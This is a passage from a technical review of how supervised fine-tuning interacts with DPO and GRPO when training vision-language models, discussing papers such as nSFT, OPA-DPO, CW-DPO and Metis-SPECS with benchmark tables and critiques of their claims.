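Such a test already existed. At the 2025 CVPR computer vision conference, Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision*, argued that DPO beats further SFT mainly because it learns from rejected responses. As they point out, the DPO gradient adds to the SFT gradient only a term for the rejected response and a weight on both terms. (Their published derivation gets the weight wrong. It omits the sigmoid, which would make the first update infinitely large, but the argument does not depend on the weight.)

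Their method, negative supervised fine-tuning (nSFT), turns the model's errors into new examples to imitate:

1. The fine-tuned model responds to a prompt from an existing dataset.
2. GPT-4 compares the response with the dataset's reference text, using a checklist of possible errors in objects, colours, counts, positions, actions and so on.
3. GPT-4 writes five short questions and correct answers, aimed mostly at the errors.
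4. SFT continues on the original example with these questions and answers added.

In one case, the photograph shows people with racquets on a tennis court, but the model described a wall of pictures and mentioned a yacht. One of the new questions is whether there is a yacht in the photograph, and the answer is no. GPT-4 was not needed for a dataset of book covers. If the model mistook a travel book for a recipe book, the new examples trained it to answer "yes" when asked if it was a travel book and "no" when asked if it was a recipe book.

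Zhu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 10,000 of LLaVA's examples. They compared nSFT with further SFT and three versions of DPO. GT-DPO treats the dataset's answer as preferred and the model's own answer as rejected. SeVa creates rejected responses by adding noise, and SIMA is a self-improvement method. In the table, GQA is a set of questions about photographs. CHAIR measures invented objects in descriptions, so a lower CHAIR score is better.

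| Training | GQA | MMBench | POPE | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 | 32.0 |
| Further SFT | 60.9 | 64.0 | 86.3 | 29.1 |
| GT-DPO | 61.6 | 63.9 | 85.9 | 30.7 |
| SeVa | 61.4 | 64.7 | 85.6 | 28.2 |
| SIMA | 62.2 | 64.9 | 86.9 | 26.2 |
| nSFT | 62.3 | 65.2 | 87.4 | 25.4 |

nSFT did best on all four tests, and it needs only one model in memory, while DPO usually needs two and PPO four. On another dataset, of short captions, SeVa gained slightly more than nSFT on general comprehension. The results support the title's claim that SFT can match preference training, at least on benchmarks like these.

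These results are weaker evidence about why nSFT helps. nSFT gave the model five new questions and answers per image, which the DPO methods did not receive, and many of them resemble POPE's questions. When GPT-4 wrote the questions without the checklist, nearly all the gains on MMBench and POPE disappeared. A stricter test would add the same number of questions about details the model had already described correctly. If those helped as much, the benefit would come from extra practice rather than from training on the model's mistakes.

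Another experiment suggests a different cause. Ordinary SFT has no reference model to keep it close to its starting point, so Zhu and colleagues added a KL penalty to a further round of SFT on 5,000 caption examples. Without the penalty, SFT scored 3.6 points below DPO on three benchmarks combined. The penalty closed 2.2 points of that gap without using any rejected responses. In this test, much of DPO's advantage came from staying close to the starting model. The same could be true of Song and colleagues' comparison, which also used SFT without a penalty.

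The choice of data also put further SFT at a disadvantage. LLaVA-1.5 had already trained on LLaVA's triples, so it could learn little from another pass over the same responses, but its own mistakes were new training data. Zhu and colleagues make a similar point to explain why gains from all the methods weakened beyond 15,000 to 20,000 examples.

Like Song and colleagues' experiments, the nSFT experiments are a limited test of SFT quality, because the starting models were all reasonably well trained. However, nSFT can address errors that appear in every response the model samples. If the model invents a yacht, for example, a reference caption can expose the error and a new training example can correct it. The correction can only be as accurate as the caption, because GPT-4 was not given the photograph.

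nSFT and DPO also correct errors differently. In one example, the model had to name the colour of a computer's desktop, and its scores for the two likeliest words changed as follows.

| Model | Score for "white" (wrong) | Score for "red" (right) | Probability of "red" if only these two are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.65 | 20.29 | 41% |
| After DPO | 19.72 | 20.32 | 65% |
| After nSFT | 20.61 | 21.33 | 67% |

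DPO made the wrong word less likely, while nSFT made the right word more likely, and the effect on the answer was almost the same. The difference may matter more for very bad responses. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 score the accuracy of 500 responses from 0 to 10 on each of three datasets, and averaged the ten lowest scores. SeVa's average was higher than nSFT's on all three, at 1.72 to 0.70 on short captions but only 2.32 to 2.30 on LLaVA's data. For the ten best responses, nSFT had the higher average on short captions and on LLaVA's data. Ten responses are a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with DPO mainly suppressing bad answers and SFT mainly strengthening good ones.

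## Experiments with reinforcement learning on checkable answers

DeepSeek-R1 and other text models popularised a two-stage recipe for reasoning, in which a cold start of SFT on written reasoning traces is followed by reinforcement learning on checkable rewards. Developers of VLMs copied it, and since early 2025 they have disagreed about whether the cold start helps. Models that went through SFT first ended up several points behind models that went straight to reinforcement learning in some experiments, and several points ahead in others.

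Most of these experiments start from the released versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, which had already learned to follow instructions. Skipping SFT therefore usually means skipping an extra round of it, and the dispute is mainly about how an extra round on reasoning traces affects such a model.

### Reinforcement learning with no SFT at all

In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) started from the pretrained Qwen2-VL-2B, which had not been instruction-tuned. They ran GRPO for 1,500 steps on synthetic questions about depth, counts and spatial relations, giving one point for a correct answer and one for the required format. The table gives accuracy on CVBench, a test of similar skills on real photographs.

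| Starting model | Before | After SFT on the same dataset | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 31.4% | 57.8% | 59.5% |
| Instruction-tuned | 55.6% | Not tested | 66.0% |

GRPO worked without SFT and slightly outperformed it. But the pretrained model had answered only 0.16% of the depth questions correctly, whereas random guessing about which of two objects is closer would score about 50%. Early in training, the model tended to write HTML code. Much of the 28-point gain must therefore have come from learning to give a usable answer.

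The instruction-tuned model finished 6.6 points higher. In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) also found that the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-VL-7B did better on mathematics after GRPO, scoring 32.5 against 30.7 for the pretrained version. Ordinary instruction tuning seems to prepare a model better for reinforcement learning.

Zhou and colleagues still preferred the pretrained model because its responses grew longer during training and began to include second thoughts such as "But wait!" The instruction-tuned model's reasoning became trivial. When asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, the model wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, then gave an answer. Rewarding longer responses made them longer but left accuracy about the same. For a developer who wants correct answers, the instruction-tuned model's higher score matters more than how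 its reasoning reads.

### Experiments in which reasoning traces did harm

Chen and colleagues built a set of 126,000 SFT examples, most of them with the help of DeepSeek-R1, which cannot process images:

1. GPT-4o wrote a detailed description of each image.
2. DeepSeek-R1 received the description and a question, and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer.
3. GPT-3.5 removed telltale phrases, such as references to a caption.
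4. Another model compared the answer with the known one, and the team discarded the example if they differed.

The last step checks only the answer, so a trace can pass even if it relies on a detail that is not in the image. The table shows how SFT on these traces affected Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average score across six mathematics benchmarks.

| SFT data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 31.8 |
| 25,000 traces | 21.6 |
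| 126,000 traces | 12.7 |
| 55,000 traces with self-reflective phrases | 21.3 |

GRPO did not recover the performance lost to SFT. The instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.8 after SFT on 25,000 traces followed by GRPO, compared with 32.5 after GRPO alone and 28.8 before either. The pretrained version scored 25.7 with SFT and 30.7 without it.

Chen and colleagues argue that SFT teaches "pseudo reasoning paths", which imitate the look of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but are long, hesitant and often wrong. They particularly blame copied phrases of self-reflection. Their own results make that explanation unlikely, because they excluded traces with such phrases from the main SFT set, and 25,000 traces from that set did as much damage as 55,000 with the phrases. In a milder version published in a journal, they accept that SFT can help models that struggle to follow reasoning instructions and conclude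 that only a minimal amount is needed, but they still report that combining SFT with GRPO lowers performance.

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result with video in *VideoAuto-R1*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on an existing set of video reasoning traces, then applied GRPO.

| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| SFT on traces | 60.1 | 64.0 | 53.8 |
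| GRPO | 66.1 | 71.2 | 56.4 |
| SFT on traces, then GRPO | 61.7 | 64.3 | 53.5 |

After GRPO, the model that skipped SFT scored 4.7 points higher on average. SFT itself lowered the average by 3.3 points, and GRPO then added only 0.5 points, compared with 2.0 without SFT. The team blames low-quality traces but did not test better ones. SFT on final answers alone, using the team's own data, raised VideoMME to 67.0 and VideoMMMU to 56.5, so SFT as such was not the problem.

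The clearest case of SFT blocking later gains from reinforcement learning is in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which used the same 34,000 questions for both stages. SFT raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score over five benchmarks from 50.3 to 51.4. GRPO raised the original model's average to 55.1 but left the fine-tuned model's at 51.4.

The averages hide how results differ between easy and hard questions. *The Synergy Dilemma* sorts questions by how often the original model answered them correctly in 16 attempts. SFT lowered accuracy on the easiest questions and raised it on the hardest, where it outperformed GRPO. GRPO gave steadier gains at every level. Many visual benchmarks consist largely of simple questions, so their averages favour GRPO, which does not lower accuracy on easy questions.

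The same team tried to get both benefits by mixing the stages. One method, which averaged 53.6, applied the SFT loss only to questions that the model never answered correctly, and GRPO to the rest. Another gave the model full traces for those questions at first, then progressively shorter opening portions, and finally nothing. It averaged 54.9, close to but not above GRPO alone.

### Matched experiments in which SFT helped

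Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested the same four released models as Chen and colleagues and got the opposite result. Their 50,000 traces came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and its 32-billion-parameter version, which both process images, and they kept only traces that reached the correct answer. The 30,000 questions for reinforcement learning came from the same source.

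The experiments used GRPO and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty and keeps sampling until it has groups that contain both right and wrong answers. The table gives averages over four mathematics benchmarks, with the weakest model first.

| Starting model | Before | SFT | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
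| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

SFT raised the final scores of the three weaker models and made almost no difference to the strongest. With GRPO, SFT raised all four scores, by 1.0 to 4.5 points. On five general visual benchmarks, the strongest model fell from 69.3 to 65.8 after DAPO alone and to 66.9 after SFT and DAPO, so SFT made the drop slightly smaller.

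A model can reach a higher final score with SFT even though reinforcement learning then adds less. DAPO added 7.9 points to the original Qwen2-VL-7B but only 2.9 after SFT, probably because the two stages taught much the same thing. The gain from DAPO was also smaller after SFT in the other two larger models. SFT increased the gain only for the weakest model, from 0.7 points to 5.0.

Training rewards alone cannot show whether SFT before reinforcement learning helps. In a test by Chen and colleagues with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model fine-tuned on 10,000 traces began GRPO with a higher reward than the model without SFT (about 0.20 against 0.05) but finished with a lower one (about 0.35 against 0.5). They interpreted this as a sign that SFT restricts what the model can later explore. Yu and colleagues also saw lower final rewards after SFT, but their fine-tuned models generally did better on new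 questions. In their runs without SFT, the reward kept rising after benchmark accuracy had begun to fall.

### Strength of the starting model

Yu and colleagues attribute their results to the strength of the starting model. In their account, a weak model learns little from GRPO until SFT raises its success rate, while a strong model already succeeds often enough to learn from it. Consistent with this, the benefit of SFT before DAPO shrinks as the starting score rises, from 7.0 points to 3.6, 1.6 and −0.1.

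Chen and colleagues' results give this some independent support. GRPO alone left their 2-billion-parameter model at 20.3, compared with 20.5 before training, while it raised the three larger instruction-tuned models by 2.4 to 3.7 points. A small model can still benefit from direct reinforcement learning if the questions are easier for it. Zhou and colleagues' instruction-tuned 2-billion-parameter model, for example, gained 10 points on spatial questions. The benefit depends on how often the model answers the training questions correctly, and its size is only a rough guide to that.

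However, a lack of mixed groups is not a complete explanation. DAPO trains only on mixed groups, yet without SFT it improved the weakest model by only 0.7 points. Some of that model's correct answers may have been lucky guesses, and reinforcing the reasoning before a lucky guess teaches the model little.

The trend may also have another cause. The same two models generated the traces for every starting model, so weaker starting models could learn more from them. The strongest starting model was itself one of the two. SFT may have helped the 2-billion-parameter model mainly by passing on a larger model's ability, and only partly by preparing it for reinforcement learning. Training each model on its own correct traces would separate these effects.

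The teams got opposite results from the same starting models. Adding SFT before GRPO lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's score by 12.7 points in one project and raised it by 4.5 in the other. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it lowered the score by 3.7 points in *The Synergy Dilemma* and raised it by 1.0 in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. The strength of the starting model therefore cannot explain the disagreement, and the cause must lie in the data, the training or the tests.

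### The source of the traces

The most obvious difference is in the traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about the images without access to them, in its own long, self-questioning style, while the Qwen models had the images and wrote more like the models being trained. SFT on responses like Qwen's should change a model less, because the model already gives their words a fairly high probability.

Chen and colleagues chose their 25,000 traces in a way that made the mismatch worse. They computed each answer's perplexity ($e^L$, where $L$ is the average loss per token) under two small Qwen models and kept the answers with the highest values. A perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 50%, and a perplexity of 5 means it is 20%. The filter therefore kept the answers that these models were least likely to write. They wanted harder and more useful examples, but high perplexity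 can also indicate an odd style or a false statement about the image.

This filter cannot be the main cause of the damage, because training on the unfiltered set of 126,000 traces lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score even further. The unfiltered set was also five times as large, so comparing the two results does not separate the filter's effect from the effect of dataset size. Training on 25,000 traces chosen at random from the unfiltered set would have separated them.

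Yu and colleagues compared trace sources directly, but only for SFT without reinforcement learning. Training on traces from the two Qwen models preserved accuracy on three general benchmarks better than training on Eureka-Distill, the set of 34,000 traces from *The Synergy Dilemma*. Yu and colleagues conclude that traces should resemble what the starting model would write.

Traces can be far from on-policy even when they come from a model in the same family. A Qwen2.5-VL model wrote the traces in Eureka-Distill, but the team had first fine-tuned it on 1,000 text problems with traces by DeepSeek-R1, which was enough to change its style. A model trained on Eureka-Distill wrote responses more than ten times as long as before and used the word "wait" 249,091 times on one benchmark, where the original model had never used it. The probability that the starting model assigns to a trace is a better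 measure of how close the trace is to on-policy than the family of the model that wrote it.

Trace source remains the most plausible explanation for the disagreement, but no experiment here isolates it, because the sets of traces also differ in their questions, length and accuracy. A clean test would have two models write traces for the same questions, match the two sets for length and correctness, and then apply the same reinforcement learning to the models fine-tuned on each set.

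### The amount of SFT and the length of the traces

Too much SFT could also make a model rigid, as Aphale and Liu found with text models on coding problems. Chen and colleagues tested smaller amounts on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. SFT on 5,000 traces before GRPO lowered the average score by 13.5% compared with GRPO alone, and using 10,000 traces improved on the 5,000-trace result by only 0.8%. They chose these traces by high perplexity too, so the test shows that even a small number of unsuitable traces can do harm, but it is weak evidence about small amounts of SFT in general.

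*The Synergy Dilemma* comes closer to isolating the effect of training length. It cut SFT on the same data from four passes to one, and GRPO still did not improve on the SFT model. Yu and colleagues made three passes over 50,000 traces and saw benefits. The number of passes therefore cannot explain why SFT helped in one project and hurt in the other, although it may affect how much harm an unsuitable dataset does.

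Another possible explanation is that Chen and colleagues ran too little reinforcement learning, since 49 steps of GRPO may be too few to undo an SFT stage. But in *The Synergy Dilemma*, GRPO ran for roughly 530 steps (two passes over 34,000 questions in batches of 128) and still produced no gain after SFT.

The length of the traces also creates a practical problem. *The Synergy Dilemma* limited responses to 4,000 tokens during GRPO. After SFT, a fifth of the responses hit that limit early in training, and the run collapsed after about 100 steps. A response cut off before its final answer receives no accuracy reward, however good its reasoning. Raising the limit to 16,000 tokens allowed training to continue but, as the final scores show, did not restore the gains from GRPO.

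### New formats and tasks

The case for SFT is strongest when the model must follow a procedure it would rarely attempt unprompted. In *Think, Look, and Revise*, Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to use an object detector, a zoom tool, an edge detector and a depth estimator. Their method, ReVISE, requires the model to call a tool in a fixed syntax and compare the result with the image. If the two disagree, the model should try again or rely on its own view. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,000 examples for SFT, including some in which a tool fails.

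| Training | CountBench | CVBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| GRPO only | 72.0 | 75.3 |
| SFT only | 72.4 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 74.9 | 83.8 |

SFT did make reinforcement learning more productive here. GRPO added 2.8 points on CVBench without SFT and 5.9 after it. One of the rewards may explain the difference. A response gained a point if it contained the term "re-examine" and ended with a correct answer, and lost a point if it contained the term but the answer was wrong. A model that never writes "re-examine" always gets zero from this reward and cannot learn from it. The SFT examples taught the model to write the term when it began to check its work.

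The comparison shows that this SFT stage helped, but not that the format was the reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model, so its examples could also have taught better spatial reasoning. Another of Cheng and colleagues' results makes this more likely, because ordinary SFT without tools brought the same 3-billion-parameter model to 82.8 on CVBench (the four category scores average 81.4), almost as high as the full method. Standard GRPO then lowered the score to 72.9, though with the 7-billion-parameter model the same sequence raised it from 79.1 to 83.3. Tool use therefore may not account for much of ReVISE's advantage on this benchmark.

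Simple formats do not seem to need SFT. *VideoAuto-R1* used only a system prompt and rewards to teach its model to give a first answer, reason about it and then give a final answer. A prompt and a format reward also stopped the pretrained 2-billion-parameter model from writing HTML. A capable model will follow such instructions at least some of the time, and reinforcement learning can build on those successes. A long exchange with several tools has more steps that can go wrong, so correct attempts are likely to be rarer.

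A new task can pose the same difficulty as a new format. The models that Wu and colleagues trained on pictures of Sudoku grids and graphs scored close to zero before SFT, so GRPO would have had few successes to reinforce. Because the team always ran SFT first, they did not measure what GRPO would have achieved alone. Their experiments show how much the design of the SFT stage can matter.

To correct the low weight that ordinary SFT gave to copying out the picture, Wu and colleagues used a method called NGDiff. It calculates the gradients of the two parts separately, $g_p$ for copying and $g_r$ for reasoning, and gives copying the weight

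$$w_p = \frac{1/\lVert g_p \rVert}{1/\lVert g_p \rVert + 1/\lVert g_r \rVert}$$

If the reasoning gradient is three times as large as the copying gradient, copying gets a weight of 0.75 and reasoning 0.25, so the two contribute equally to the update. For the Qwen model, this weighting raised the share of graph problems solved after SFT from 9.8% to 25.0%, and the share of Sudokus from 6.4% to 22.0%.

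NGDiff, a better-weighted form of SFT, solved 25.0% of the graph problems without any reinforcement learning, while GRPO raised an SFT model's score from 10.2% to 18.8%. GRPO was far more effective on Sudoku, where it raised a model's score from 18.4% to 50.6%. NGDiff's gains were smaller on ordinary images. On HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucination, it scored 64.5, compared with 61.2 for standard SFT and 63.6 for standard SFT followed by GRPO. Wu and colleagues did not run GRPO on models trained with NGDiff, so it is still unknown whether NGDiff's advantage would last through reinforcement learning.

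## Other ways to prepare a model for preference training

Ordinary SFT can leave a model poorly prepared for preference training because the training responses may be ones the model would rarely write itself, and because they don't show it which errors to avoid. Several projects have changed the SFT stage to fix one of these problems, and some developers have removed images from the SFT data.

### Correcting the model's own responses

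Yang and colleagues designed OPA-DPO (on-policy alignment DPO) to reduce hallucination. They sort the preference pairs from earlier work into three classes and find a weakness in each.

| Class | Preferred response | Rejected response | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination injection | A reference response | A response with errors added on purpose | The model may never make those errors |
| Hallucination recognition | The model's response, corrected by a person or a stronger model | The model's original response | The model may be very unlikely to write the correction |
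| Self-evolution | The better of two responses from the model | The worse of the two | Both may contain the same error |

OPA-DPO uses corrections, but first makes them more likely through SFT:

1. LLaVA-1.5 responds to 4,800 prompts about images.
2. GPT-4V sees the image and a reference response, scores each sentence for hallucination, and rewrites only the faulty ones.
3. SFT trains the model on the corrected and reference responses for two passes, updating only LoRA weights.
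4. DPO starts from this model, uses it as the reference model too, and runs for four passes with the original responses as the rejected ones.

The reference responses, which the paper calls "ground truth", are the preferred responses from RLAIF-V, a dataset in which a model judged pairs of model-written responses. They can therefore contain errors.

The DPO loss also has two additions. One compares the probability of a good response given the real image with its probability when 30% of the pixels are masked. The other penalises lowering the probability of the preferred response. The table shows results on AMBER, a test in which models describe 1,004 images that have detailed object labels. Coverage is the share of labelled objects that the descriptions mention.

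| Training after LLaVA-1.5's own SFT | 7B: descriptions with hallucinations | 7B: coverage | 13B: descriptions with hallucinations | 13B: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7% | 51.6% | 31.8% | 51.9% |
| SFT step only | 23.2% | 52.8% | 21.4% | 54.1% |
| DPO step only | 22.6% | 48.0% | 27.5% | 50.4% |
| SFT step, then DPO | 11.6% | 47.9% | 12.8% | 48.3% |

SFT and DPO together did much better than either alone, but it is less clear whether SFT made DPO more effective. In the 7-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the hallucination rate by 12.1 points without the SFT step and by 11.6 points after it, so the two gains roughly added up. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO lowered the rate by 4.3 points without the SFT step and by 8.6 points after it, which is better evidence that SFT prepared the model for DPO.

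The smaller model also needed less data with the SFT step. It hallucinated in 15.1% of descriptions when trained on 2,400 examples with the step, compared with 22.6% when trained on 4,800 examples without it. But the SFT step added training, and no run used the same amount of extra training for more DPO instead.

Some of the improvement came from more cautious answers. Coverage fell by about four points in both models, and DPO caused the drop, since the SFT step alone had slightly raised coverage. On the hardest part of POPE, the yes-or-no test for objects, the smaller model answered "yes" less often, which raised its precision from 89.1% to 95.6% but lowered its accuracy from 84.9% to 82.6%. When the training loss did not include the comparison between real and masked images, 15.7% of the smaller model's descriptions got stuck repeating a phrase, up from 0.6%.

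### Whether DPO can learn a very unlikely response

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO can "never" learn a preferred response with near-zero probability, because the KL divergence goes to infinity as the reference model's probability for the response goes to zero. But a language model never assigns a response a probability of exactly zero, and the KL penalty grows only logarithmically as the response becomes rarer.

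The cheapest way to raise a response's probability from $q$ to $p$ is to scale down all the others equally. The KL divergence is then

$$p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For a response whose probability rises from one in a billion to 10%, the KL divergence is $1.84 - 0.09$, or about 1.75 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in OPA-DPO, the penalty is 0.175. If the response's reward is 1 higher than that of the alternatives, the change raises the average reward by only 0.1, which is less than the penalty. If the reward is 2 higher, the gain is 0.2, which exceeds the penalty, and the KL-penalised optimum gives the response a probability of 33%.

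A 100-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 50% is far rarer, with a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Raising that probability to 10% incurs a penalty of about 6.6 nats, which is less than four times as large, although the response is $10^{21}$ times as rare. The penalty is always finite, but it can easily exceed the reward.

The paper's second argument is that a single update makes the DPO margin so large that later updates vanish. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, the margin reaches 2 only when the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's has grown by a factor of 485 million, and the update is then still 12% of its maximum size. The margin can also grow without the preferred response becoming more likely, which is a more serious obstacle.

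The measurements support the method better than the explanation. On 200 heavily corrected responses, DPO without the SFT step barely changed the token probabilities, while the full method raised them substantially. Most of that increase came from SFT. In the smaller model, SFT changed the token probabilities by an average of 0.276 nats per token. The DPO that followed changed them by only 0.025, less than the 0.039 from DPO without SFT.

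DPO changed the model slightly less after SFT had made the corrections likely, which suggests that their rarity wasn't what had limited DPO. The learning rate is a simpler explanation, since it started 20 times as high for SFT as for DPO. DPO without the SFT step also cut the smaller model's hallucination rate by about a third, so the model did learn from pairs with unlikely corrections. A short round of SFT still looks like a way to make corrections more likely with little compute, even though DPO doesn't strictly require it.

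### Adding wrong responses to SFT

OPA-DPO changes which responses SFT imitates. *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, by Zhang, Cai and colleagues, introduces cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO), which shows the model wrong responses during SFT as well as ones to imitate. This is meant to prevent a side effect of training on "easy negatives", rejected responses to which the model already assigns very low probability. Lowering their probability further teaches the model little, and most of the freed probability goes to the response that was already the most likely, which makes the model overconfident and its answers less varied.

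In the first stage, each example has a correct caption $y^+$ and a slightly wrong one $y^-$, which might call a boy's blue sweater red. The loss, with both terms averaged over a batch, is

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(y^+) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; C + \log \pi_\theta(y^-)\right)$$

The first term is ordinary SFT. The second applies only while the average loss on the wrong captions, the method's "gentle negatives", is below the threshold $C$, meaning the model still assigns them too much probability. This term lowers their probability, with a strength set by $\lambda$.

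The constraint in the formula limits how likely the wrong captions can be and sets no minimum, although the paper's text describes it as guaranteeing them enough probability. The method is better understood as SFT with a mild push away from likely mistakes. Song and colleagues had suggested something similar when they noted that only DPO had used the rejected responses in their comparison.

The second stage is DPO with a "cooling weight" on the rejected response's part of the margin:

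$$w = \sigma\left(\frac{\bar{\ell} - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token. The weight is 0.5 when $\bar{\ell}$ equals the chosen floor and falls to 0.12 when $\bar{\ell}$ is $2\tau$ below it, so easy negatives have little influence.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, using three-quarters of their data for the first stage and the rest for the second. GPT-4o wrote the slightly altered captions for the second stage. In the table, CIDEr measures how closely captions match human-written ones, and MMMU, like MMBench, tests models on a broad range of visual questions.

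| Training | CIDEr on COCO | MMMU | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128.8 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| Cooled DPO only | 137.6 | 71.8 | 86.3 |
| Ordinary SFT, then cooled DPO | 138.9 | 72.8 | 88.4 |
| Softened SFT only | 140.7 | 72.9 | 86.7 |
| Softened SFT, then cooled DPO | 142.6 | 74.6 | 89.6 |

An ordinary SFT stage before DPO added 1.3 points on captions, 1.0 on MMMU and 2.1 on MMBench. Softening that stage added a further 3.7, 1.8 and 1.2 points, respectively. On captions, softened SFT without DPO beat ordinary SFT followed by DPO.

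Softened SFT used wrong captions, which ordinary SFT did not, so part of its advantage may come from that extra information. It also seems to matter that the penalty is mild. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the penalty with a hard constraint, the caption score was 139.2, almost the same as with ordinary SFT. Softened SFT also kept the model's entropy higher, while ordinary SFT reduced it quickly. Aphale and Liu had found a similar loss of entropy in the text model that did worst after long SFT.

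Preference training can still make a well-prepared model worse. After softened SFT, ordinary DPO on 10,000 simple examples gave a caption score of 137.2, lower than the score without DPO. The resulting model often put more than 80% of the probability on a single next token, compared with 50% to 60% after cooled DPO.

### A cold start that teaches the format

*Metis-SPECS* goes further and uses DPO for the cold start before GRPO. An SFT cold start on reasoning traces teaches the answer format, the style of reasoning and the solutions all at once. The alternative is to teach mainly the format at first and leave better reasoning to reinforcement learning. The method starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and has four steps:

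1. A brief run of GRPO produces an exploratory model that reasons somewhat better.
2. This model and the original one answer questions in a format with separate tags around the reasoning and the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checks that the reasoning in each preferred response agrees with its answer. The rejected responses are also correct but have a faulty format, for example with the tags removed.
3. DPO, with an added SFT loss on the preferred responses, trains the original model on 9,000 of these pairs.
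4. GRPO trains the result, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0.5 for the right format.

The table gives averages over five benchmarks of general and mathematical questions.

| Source and content of the pairs | After the cold start | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| No cold start | 43.3 | 47.9 |
| Own responses, differing in format | 47.3 | 50.0 |
| Differing in format and correctness | 47.7 | 48.7 |
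| 72-billion-parameter teacher | 44.9 | 49.0 |
| 32-billion-parameter teacher | 42.9 | 46.4 |

The paper's headline result is a 12.2-point gain on MathVista over the untrained model, but GRPO without a cold start gains 9.2 points. Across the five benchmarks, the cold start adds 2.1 points to GRPO alone. Even this comparison favours the full method, because the full method's preferred responses came from a model already trained with a round of GRPO.

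This head start may also explain why training on format raised the average by four points before the final GRPO stage. The preferred responses contained the better model's reasoning as well as its tags, and the SFT loss trained the original model to imitate both. The method therefore separates format from reasoning less cleanly than its design suggests.

The model that learned from the 32-billion-parameter teacher ended up performing worse than the one with no cold start. *Metis-SPECS* attributes this to the teacher's responses being the least similar to the starting model's own. That fits the explanation that unfamiliar reasoning traces caused much of the harm in other projects.

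To compare this with an SFT cold start, the same project ran SFT on the preferred responses alone. The model with the DPO cold start began GRPO with a higher score on MEGA-Bench, a broad set of visual tasks, and stayed ahead throughout. One proposed reason is that DPO leaves the model with more varied responses, but the measured difference is small. With the largest sample, the model averaged 1.96 plausible next tokens after DPO, 1.93 after SFT and 1.92 before either, so SFT had not made its responses less varied.

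The DPO cold start also includes an SFT loss. Without that loss, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses both fell during training, as Razin and colleagues had found in text models. With it, the preferred responses became more likely. The experiment therefore supports adding rejected responses to the cold start more than it supports removing SFT.

### Choosing which fine-tuned model to train further

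In *Metis-SPECS*, the pairs that differed in both format and correctness gave the best model before GRPO but not after it, so choosing the cold start by its immediate score would have been a mistake. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of text models on mathematics with SFT and GRPO, using more than a million GPU-hours, and averaged scores over seven benchmarks.

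Repeating the same SFT examples often raised the score after SFT without improving the final model. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving for up to four passes of SFT, but passes beyond the second did not raise its score after GRPO. Qwen3-4B improved greatly with SFT, but more passes lowered its final score. Mistral also improved quickly during SFT when trained on the shortest solutions, but it then gained less from GRPO than models trained on randomly chosen solutions.

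In most experiments, two passes over half the examples produced better models than one pass over all of them, whether the models were compared before or after GRPO.

Kang and colleagues propose two better predictors of the final result. One is the loss on held-out examples from the SFT dataset, which eventually rises with too many passes even while benchmark scores improve. The other is Pass@64, the chance that a model answers a question correctly at least once in 64 attempts. They sampled 256 responses to each question and, when $c$ of them were correct, estimated this chance as

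$$1 - \binom{256-c}{64} \Big/ \binom{256}{64}$$

With four correct responses out of 256, single-attempt accuracy is 1.6% but Pass@64 is 69%.

Two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly on this measure. Suppose both have a single-attempt accuracy of 20%. One always solves the same fifth of the questions and never solves the rest, while the other has a 20% chance of solving each question. The first has a Pass@64 of 20%, and its GRPO groups are all uniform, so they provide no learning signal. The second has a Pass@64 of nearly 100%, and 83% of its groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers.

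The table shows how well each measure predicted the ranking of the models after GRPO, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| What varied in SFT | Model | Single-attempt score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | Not comparable | 0.94 |
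| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | Not comparable | 0.98 |

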